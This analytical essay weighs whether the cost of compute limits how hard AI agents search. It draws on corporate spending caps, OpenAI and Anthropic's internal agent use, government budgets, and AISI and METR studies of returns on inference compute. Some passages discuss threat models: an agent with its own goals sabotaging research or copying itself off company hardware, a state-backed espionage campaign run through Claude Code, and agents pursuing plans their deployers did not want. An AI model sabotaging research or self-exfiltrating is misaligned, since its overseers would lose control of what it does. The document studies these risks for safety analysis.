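Most caps have exceptions, which tend to favor valuable work. Uber considers requests for more case by case, and Apple employees can ask senior leaders. At a travel-technology company that Huang and colleagues interviewed, most employees get $200 a month, but the allowance can rise to tens of thousands of dollars depending on role and seniority. A cybersecurity company lets people exceed their limit and alerts their manager, who is expected to talk to them about it.

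An airline in the same set of interviews has no standard allowance per person. Its finance team sets aside a percentage of each project's expected revenue for expenses, including tokens. If the percentage stays the same, a project with 100 times the expected revenue gets 100 times the budget. A deployer whose returns grow with the logarithm of spending would also set budgets in proportion to a project's value.

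Some companies set no cap on spending. About half of the 15 businesses in Gergely's interviews had decided not to restrain it, though many were starting to measure what they got for the money. The healthcare company wanted its developers to spend more. Huang and colleagues found that some firms without limits gave employees so little access to AI that the cost didn't matter, while others thought the extra output justified the bill. SemiAnalysis has no limit either, and a handful of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day.

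### Caps as evidence for the argument from cost

The spending caps are good evidence that companies care what agents cost, even when they could easily afford more. Apple, one of the richest firms in the world, decided that $300 a day was too much for some of its engineers. Tilo reports that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected annual bill of over $1 billion.

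Company spending caps are weaker evidence that agents stop early on any particular task. Companies set them based on what employees spend on all their work, much of it trivial. According to leaked audio obtained by 404 Media, Accenture wanted to stop nontechnical staff from using up tokens on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. ITPro reports that Accenture still meant to give engineers plenty of tokens. A company can sharply cut spending on trivial work without reducing what it would pay for its most valuable project.

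A dollar cap also allows more work as tokens get cheaper. Roytburg reports that the average price paid by Ramp's customers fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, partly because vendors cut prices and partly because customers switched to cheaper models. Uber's $1,500 cap buys about 1.3 billion tokens at the March price and 2.2 billion at the September price. An employee could spend the full amount on one run without asking for approval.

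For the same reason, lower spending doesn't necessarily mean that agents do less work. Roytburg writes that Ramp's top 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Anthropic's average price per token fell by 22% between the start of August and early September. A firm that spent 10% less while its price per token fell by that much would have bought about 15% more tokens.

The argument from cost holds up fairly well for ordinary work. Typical users spend little, and employers step in when heavy users spend more than their work seems to be worth, though sometimes only after months of waste. But if a company lets managers approve more money for important projects, its spending limit depends on the value of the task, which is the first premise of the objection.

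## Who pays for the most effort: AI companies, governments and large firms

Uber and Apple have caps, but they buy their AI from other companies. An AI company running its own model gets no bill for tokens, and a government can pay for an agent's work out of a secret budget. The objection to the argument from cost depends mainly on AI companies, governments and the richest firms. Outsiders know more about the AI companies than about the other two groups, because OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own use of agents in 2026.

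### What tokens cost an AI company

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at API prices. The Rundown AI pointed out that this doesn't show what the company pays to run the models. An outside customer pays the list price for a million tokens, but when an OpenAI employee uses them, the company bears an opportunity cost, which is whatever else its chips could have done in that time.

Suppose an AI company has a chip that can produce tokens that would sell for $10 in an hour, using 30 cents of electricity. If the company has already paid for the chip and it would otherwise sit idle, an hour of agent work costs 30 cents. If customers are waiting for capacity, the same hour costs about $10 in lost sales. If the company would have used the chip for a training run that it values at $25 an hour, the hour costs $25, which is more than the list price.

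The deployer's stopping rule should use this cost. On the logarithmic returns curve, the number of tokens worth using is inversely proportional to the cost per token. A company with idle chips would therefore use 33 times as many tokens on a task as a customer paying the list price, while a company with the $25 training run would use only 40% as many as that customer. On the saturating curve, where the agent soon stops improving, even a company with idle chips would use only about 3.5 million extra tokens.

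OpenAI doesn't seem to have many idle chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model on August 7 because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover training, but agents compete for the same kind of hardware.

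In a survey for OpenAI's November report, 101 people said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. This suggests that they value the agents highly, although the question was hypothetical. It also covered the agents' work as a whole, whereas the stopping rule depends on the value of the last few tokens, which could be close to zero.

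### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's September report put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same main title as the September report, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its October figures. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

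| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use, at API prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Average agent runtime per researcher, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about as much in a day as Jellyfish's 99th-percentile user did in all of May. At that rate, the researcher would have reached Uber's $1,500 monthly cap before the end of the first day.

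The median researcher used $2,400 and the top tenth each used at least $23,000, so the mean was at least $3,260. A lognormal curve fitted to the two figures gives a mean of about $11,400. That is probably too high, since a similar curve overstated the mean in Vantage's data by about a third.

Agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. If the runtime and dollar figures cover the same people, an hour of agent work cost at least $71 at API prices, which is not obviously cheaper than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI presumably pays much less than the list price, gets more done in an hour of agent work than in an hour of human work, or both.

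eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 measures only how long its agents ran, which came to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that the company's researchers worked, but runtime can include hours spent on failed approaches.

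Many of these hours overlap. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Eighty-four percent of Jellyfish's users never ran more than two. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that by June, the company's 99th-percentile users were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the same as two and a half agents running around the clock.

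Median use in OpenAI's research department also grew quickly, and was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for the research group Epoch AI, measured the growth by valuing use at API prices. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher from $2,400 a day to nearly $10 million a day, so a shortage of chips would presumably slow the growth long before then. Growth may already be slowing for typical researchers, since median use rose by 62% between September and October, while use at the 90th percentile rose by 105%. Some of the increase may not reflect more work, since OpenAI said it could partly come from a shift to more expensive models and changes in the software that runs the agents.

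OpenAI attributed its employees' heavy use partly to "broad, low-friction access" to agents. Like the Meta employees who ran agents to climb a leaderboard, OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own tokens. OpenAI's figures therefore show that the company is willing to provide a great deal of computation, but not that all of it was worth the money. OpenAI also benefits if customers follow its example. Its *The work now within reach* cites the 3.1 figure while explaining that OpenAI's pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value.

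### What the researchers use it for

Most of the work is routine. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Attendance had fallen at the office hours that several internal teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team had stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

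The agents' success rates have risen a lot but vary by task. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the models may not have improved as much as these figures suggest.

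Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run models and serve them to users. If attempts were independent, a success would take an average of 1.3 attempts for monitoring and four for writing this code. Low success rates can therefore raise spending even when nobody is trying to get an exceptionally good result.

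People also remain closely involved. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed in the fall complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop." They attributed the ideas they had sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

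OpenAI's percentiles don't show how much of a researcher's daily total goes to any one task, but the kinds of work OpenAI describes suggest that most of the total goes to small and medium-sized jobs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

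For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help competitors. So even at the companies that disclose the most, outsiders see only part of what the effort achieves.

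### Buying a single discovery

The mathematics projects fit the objection better. If each of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI put on the Navier-Stokes problem cost $71 an hour, the $1 million prize would have paid for less than an hour and a half of their work. The company may have used cheaper agents, but it clearly had more to gain than the prize, because a famous proof advertises the model and shows the company what the model can do.

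In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18 and translated it the next day into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Automatic checking makes a long search more attractive to the deployer. Without it, someone has to read each promising attempt, and the cost of expert time can limit the search well before token costs do. OpenAI released a collection of other mathematical results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. A company that can check proofs by computer can run thousands of agents without hiring thousands of mathematicians, and it knows when an agent has succeeded.

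Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed in the summer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that on November 20 Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so the agents' computation was only part of the effort.

The length of the proof is weak evidence of what the search cost. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean. If Claude wrote all of it at about 12 tokens per line, the final text came to about 200 million tokens, which would cost about $5,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. A version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines, which would cost about $23 by the same calculation. The failed attempts that came before the proof could have cost thousands of times as much as either version.

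Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search through DNA data for unknown families of proteins. About 950 agents worked on it for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. At $10 to $100 per agent-hour, the list price would be between $200,000 and $2 million.

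Anthropic paid for this search without knowing whether it would find anything useful, and in early October the enzyme system's function was still unknown. The company had set up the research group partly to learn whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries, so it would have learned something even from a failed search. The agent-hours may understate the work behind the result. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

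In another project, Anthropic capped Claude's spending at $10,000 per target when designing proteins that attach to particular molecules, according to *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). The money paid for roughly 2,500 hours of rented computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic acknowledged that this was more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford.

Anthropic then used an unreleased model to speed up more than 30 biology models, about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. If the whole $10,000 had been spent on running such models, a fourfold speedup would cut the cost of the same work to $2,500. A designer with a small budget could then afford searches that had recently required Anthropic's money, and Anthropic could do four times as much searching for the same price.

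### The strongest models go to work inside first

AI companies may also be using better agents than their customers can buy. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI. They argued that the most advanced systems will first be used through internal deployment, which they define as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it.

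Their reasoning is mainly economic. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies, so a model that can do some of their work is worth a great deal there. If the model also helps to build a better one, the leading company can extend its lead. Selling access gives competitors the same help, so a company might keep its best systems for its own use. Stix and colleagues thought some systems might never be released.

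Companies have done part of what they predicted. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models by late July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the days before September 8, which gave it a head start of at least six weeks. The Navier-Stokes result, the summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis and the speedup of the biology models all relied on unreleased models. But competition pushes companies to sell what they have, and OpenAI has continued to release strong models soon after developing them. Companies also sometimes restrict internal use. In August, OpenAI limited its own researchers' work with Astra before any customer could use it.

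Dollars don't measure effort very well when models differ. If an AI company's internal model needs a tenth as many tokens as a public one to find a particular plan, a $1,000 run inside the company can search as far as a $10,000 run outside it at the same token price. The company may also pay less for each token. A safeguard based on cost could therefore hold for customers but fail inside the company, even if both spend the same amount.

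METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes the risks from models that a company hasn't released. Thieves could steal such a model, employees could misuse it, and an agent with goals of its own could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's hardware. Safety testing often takes place just before release, which makes sense when the main danger is to or from a product's users, but can be too late for these risks. METR therefore recommended that companies test a model for dangerous capabilities before they use it widely in-house.

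Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap in public knowledge of how companies use AI internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have since narrowed that gap, but mostly by publishing averages. A figure for the most computation either company has used on one task would be much more useful here.

### Governments

Governments may have more reason than anyone to pay for AI agents to search very intensively. Breaking a code or finding a flaw in an enemy's network can be worth far more than any commercial product, and the value often depends on doing it before a rival does. But most of the evidence about governments concerns contracts, which don't show how hard any agent worked.

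In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop agents for national security work. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* mentions a later Pentagon deal that OpenAI signed after Anthropic declined. This suggests that money alone may not be enough to get a particular company's model.

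The $200 million ceiling is the most the department can spend under a whole contract, including staff and software. A research organization with 1,000 people using agents at OpenAI's estimated October average of $11,400 per person per day would spend that much in about 18 days. The comparison is rough because the headcount and the average are both assumptions, but it suggests that a leading AI company can put more computation into agents than the best-known defense contracts would buy.

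Civilian departments have sometimes paid almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Such offers are meant to win future business and are weak evidence of what an agency would pay to solve a hard problem.

Governments also pay for scientific research. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the US Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The order calls for agents to test hypotheses and automate research. A national laboratory can give a project a large share of a supercomputer without buying tokens, but other research then has to wait, just as other work waits when an AI company commits its own chips to a project.

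Intelligence agencies are the hardest to assess. The United States disclosed that its National Intelligence Program received $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, but it keeps nearly all of the breakdown secret. At $2 per million tokens, one-thousandth of that budget would buy about 38 trillion tokens, compared with the more than 60 trillion that Meta's employees used in 30 days. An agency could therefore easily afford a very large search, but outsiders can only infer whether any agency has run one.

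The best-documented operation by a state involved a fairly modest use of agents. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers used a commercial product, and nothing in the account suggests they needed a bigger budget than a medium-sized firm could afford.

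The attack is therefore weak evidence that governments will pay for extreme effort. If anything, it is better evidence that a small budget doesn't prevent harm. But the people directing the agent wanted the break-ins, so the case doesn't show what an agent would do if a hard search led it away from what its deployer wanted.

Fear of a rival can also lead governments to spend heavily. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, when officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. A government that believed a rival was close to an equally important discovery might use every chip it could get to make the discovery first. But officials normally must work within annual budgets and justify large purchases, and a classified project may have access to far fewer chips than a commercial one.

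### Large firms

A large firm usually pays the list price, minus any discount it negotiates. Unlike an AI company, it receives a bill that its managers can compare with the cost of having people do the work. Two large programming projects in 2026 show how much cheaper agents can be.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

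If that team had five people who each cost $250,000 a year, the work would have cost between $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The AI bill was 5% to 10% of that. The lead engineer's time, worth about $73,000 at the same rate, brings the total to $193,000, not counting the supporting team. GitHub could have spent several times as much on tokens and still saved money.

The other project was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. At $250,000 a year, 11 working days of that engineer's time cost about $11,000. If three engineers would have needed a year to convert the code by hand, at a cost of $750,000, using Claude would have saved money as long as the AI bill was below about $739,000.

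Bun is an awkward example of an outside customer because Anthropic had bought it in December 2025. The tokens probably cost Anthropic far less than their list price, and a successful conversion was good publicity for Claude. GitHub also sells AI programming tools. A bank or drug company that doesn't sell agents might have been less willing to try either project.

Such firms seem to use agents less intensively. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that 21% of weekly users at what it calls frontier firms used plugins, which connect an agent to company tools and data, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. Plugin use doesn't show that a firm pays for long searches, but a firm whose agents can't reach its data has fewer valuable problems to give them.

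In both rewrites, the deployer paid for a lot of work and then stopped. A rewrite is finished when the new program does what the old one did and passes its tests. Paying agents to continue after that would bring little benefit, however much the firm had saved. Both cases fit the argument from cost, but they also show that a firm will let agents work for weeks or months when the alternative is a team of engineers.

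### Large budgets and maximal effort

Any deployer with other uses for its money or chips would stop paying for computation while more of it could improve the result. The objection still holds if some deployers pay for so much effort that cost no longer keeps the agent from finding extreme plans.

The evidence supports little more than the claim that large firms budget heavily for valuable projects. GitHub's bill shows what the job cost, but not how much the company would have paid if the agents had kept failing. A firm facing a loss of $1 billion might pay for a far longer search, but we can't tell from the rewrites whether it would.

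The argument that governments pay for the most effort is based mostly on what they have to gain and how they have acted in past emergencies. These make heavy spending plausible, especially during a race with a rival, but the public contracts and the one well-documented espionage campaign don't show a government paying for an exceptionally intensive search on a single task.

The evidence about AI companies is much stronger. They have put hundreds or thousands of agents on one problem, and their researchers routinely use agents more in a day than most programmers do in months. But they also set limits. Anthropic capped spending on each protein target, and OpenAI's research teams have many other uses for the chips an agent takes up.

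The kind of task may matter as much as the size of the budget. A company paying for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can stop once Lean accepts one. Work on improving AI models has no such endpoint, because even a model that runs four times as fast could be made faster, and each improvement can be worth a great deal to a company competing with others. AI companies therefore have the strongest reason to keep paying for more effort when their agents are working on the next generation of AI.

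## What larger budgets buy in capability

AI companies can afford enormous amounts of agent work, but that matters to the objection only if the extra work achieves something. Researchers can test this by giving agents the same tasks with different token limits. How performance changes as the limit rises varies greatly between kinds of task.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers seven benchmarks and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models attempted command-line tasks (TerminalBench), changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The study also included earlier AISI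 results on hacking, in which ten models had tried 71 short challenges and five had tried a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the agent received a correct-or-incorrect result for each answer, or a point score on HealthBench. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

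McFadyen and colleagues describe their token limits as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The usual limits vary, and the most generous published tests of programming agents already allowed millions of tokens. The table therefore shows only the gain from raising the limit beyond the top of the usual range, averaged across models. The last column gives each gain on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
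|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench both gained 0.3 points, but HealthBench agents had 625 times the usual limit and SWE-Bench Pro agents had less than twice theirs. TerminalBench's small gain came from only 37% more tokens, so its score was still rising fairly steeply. *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up by AISI, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. Programming agents benefit from large budgets, but the usual tests already capture most of the benefit.

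The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable. The test had only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain was less than one and a half problems. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the problems.

All the models used the same simple setup, and McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what extra tokens can do. A rich deployer could hire engineers to build a better setup for its task.

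### Whether the curves were still rising

An agent may run out of tokens while it is still improving. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate y at the token limit with the rate at half the limit:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling in tokens by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. If an agent goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, g is about 5, so another tenfold increase would add about 5 points if the curve kept its latest slope. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as having leveled off if g was below 1.

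On the short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Each of the ten models made 355 attempts at the hacking challenges, and just two late successes were enough for a model to count as still improving. Other evidence suggests larger gains. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

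### Why newer models gain more

Until recently, a bigger budget rarely changed the result of a hacking test. AISI explains that many older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. An agent that has gone wrong after 20 million tokens can make good use of the next 20 million only if it notices the mistake and goes back.

McFadyen and colleagues examined whether newer models solve tasks that older models couldn't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks and failing less often, and the hardest tasks tend to need the most tokens.

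AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take to do it. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. At $2 per million tokens, these tasks cost about a cent, a few dollars and a few thousand dollars respectively. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides progress on the tasks where newer models have improved most.

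AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The limit per hour of human work therefore rose from about 1.3 million tokens to 3.6 million, or from $2.50 to about $7 at the same price per token. Even at $7 an hour, the agents were far cheaper than a security expert.

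An agent may run up a large bill because its task is large rather than because it works harder on each part. The nonprofit Redwood Research makes this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent that spends ten times as much on a project ten times as long spends the same amount on each part. GitHub's $120,000 rewrite was expensive mainly because there was so much code. Total spending can therefore greatly overstate how hard an agent searched for a high score.

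Redwood Research expects spending to rise in proportion to task length only up to a point that depends on the model. Beyond that point, returns get worse, though extra spending may remain worthwhile for a long time on tasks with easily checked answers. As an illustration, it suggests that eight times the computation might let an agent handle tasks twice as long. At that rate, spending 1,000 times as much could let the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

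### How a logarithmic axis hides the cost

Researchers usually plot these results with a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the cost by the same amount. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) argues that this makes disappointing returns look like steady progress. If an agent gains 10 percentage points from every tenfold increase in tokens, at a fixed price of $2 per million, each further 10-point gain multiplies the total cost by ten.

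| Tokens | Chance of success | Cost | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | $2 | |
| 10 million | 50% | $20 | $1.80 |
| 100 million | 60% | $200 | $18 |
| 1 billion | 70% | $2,000 | $180 |

The four results form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the last 10 points cost 100 times as much as the first 10. On an ordinary chart, the first two results would sit almost on top of each other at the left edge, and the line would flatten sharply.

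Ord's example was OpenAI's o3, which did well on a set of visual puzzles soon after the company introduced o1. The most expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. This result was only a short distance to the right of o1's on the chart, although it used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1.

Even $180 per point is a bargain for a deployer with $10 million at stake, since each point is then worth $100,000.

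### METR's expenditure horizon

AISI's tests show whether more tokens help, but not whether they are a better buy than human work. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better buy only below that budget. The measure works only if returns on spending shrink faster for agents than for people, because otherwise there is no budget at which people overtake agents.

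METR estimated how much labor improvements took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken 142 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, and settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

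METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, an improvement that would have cost around $3,750 in human labor. If its run used the full $10,000, it cost well over twice as much as the human labor would have.

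The agents spent 70% to 90% of the money on chips for their experiments. METR thought a more efficient setup would cost much less, but did not expect it to find much larger improvements. The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs. If a 1% improvement by people costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

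The progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make during their runs was random variation in timing. The same program takes a slightly different time on each run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will appear to improve the program even if none of the changes does anything. A larger budget increases this apparent improvement because the agent can try more changes. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of 100 useless changes will look about 0.75% faster on average, and the best of 10,000 will look about 1.2% faster.

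METR checked the claimed improvements by running each one at least 40 more times, and the gains from the two older models disappeared. Noise inflated the newer models' scores too, but some of their changes were real. GPT-5.5, for example, studied its training logs and found a faster way to load data. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

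More recent models do better. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power for AI, ran 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days and Opus 4.8 for three, but Fable 5 was also well ahead after one day, when the published scores imply it had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 about 16%. Fable 5 took another 7.7 days to close the next 41%.

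### One long run or several

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems that had no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly or making code faster. It compared each long run with making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

When the best answer wins, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the attempts. If one deployer pays for ten attempts and a rival pays for one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first deployer wins 10 times out of 11. This is Tullock's contest model with attempts in place of dollars, and it holds however quickly the improvements from extra attempts shrink. A company can therefore have good reason to outspend a rival even if its winning answer is only slightly better.

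Long runs did better than independent attempts at first, because the agents could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less by continuing than they would have from fresh attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and becomes less able to abandon it. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the best human contestants improved faster as time went on. In the one contest where Liu and colleagues could compare progress hour by hour, the top ten people overtook both agents within days.

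A deployer with plenty of money can get around part of this problem by starting over with new runs. On one packing problem, three runs sharing 100 million tokens beat a single run with the same total, by a margin equivalent to winning about 82% of the time. They also beat ten shorter runs. The best split depends on the model and the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, with a limit of 10 million tokens, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

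### Comparing the results

AISI found that agents were still improving at its largest budget, while METR found that they soon became less cost-effective than people. One reason is that AISI's budgets were much smaller. At $2 per million tokens, its largest limit of 100 million tokens costs $200. METR's runs cost up to $10,000, or 50 times as much, so an agent could do well throughout AISI's range and still become less cost-effective than people long before reaching METR's maximum.

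The tasks also differed. AISI counted how many tasks an agent solved out of a varied set, so a bigger budget could let the agent solve the next hardest ones. METR's agents all worked on one program that skilled people had been improving for almost two years, and most of the easy improvements had already been made.

The autumn's mathematical proofs involved newer models and probably far more money. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) links to an earlier article on the Navier-Stokes proof titled *OpenAI spent millions to solve this*. The proofs show that a very large search can succeed where smaller efforts had failed for more than a century. But neither company has published how the chance of success changed with the budget, so the proofs don't show how much additional spending helps.

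Anthropic failed with the Riemann hypothesis in the summer but later succeeded, which could have been due to more computation, a better model or Levent Alpöge's guidance. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge announced the proof without disclosing how much computing power it took.

### Tasks that reward a rich deployer

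Large budgets help most when an agent can check its answers and keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, attempts after the first raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the agent knew whether its answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't.

Even the 9 points overstate what a customer would get. The study counted an attempt without feedback as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. A customer without the answer key wouldn't know which answer to use. On HealthBench, agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

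On some tasks, an agent stops producing new answers before it uses up its budget. The study ended an attempt when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Every HealthBench attempt without feedback ended this way before reaching its token limit. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback used all their tokens, so a deployer with a bigger budget could have continued them.

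Good judgment is harder to buy with a larger budget. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A larger budget might have produced a useful design, but experts would have had to read every extra one to find it.

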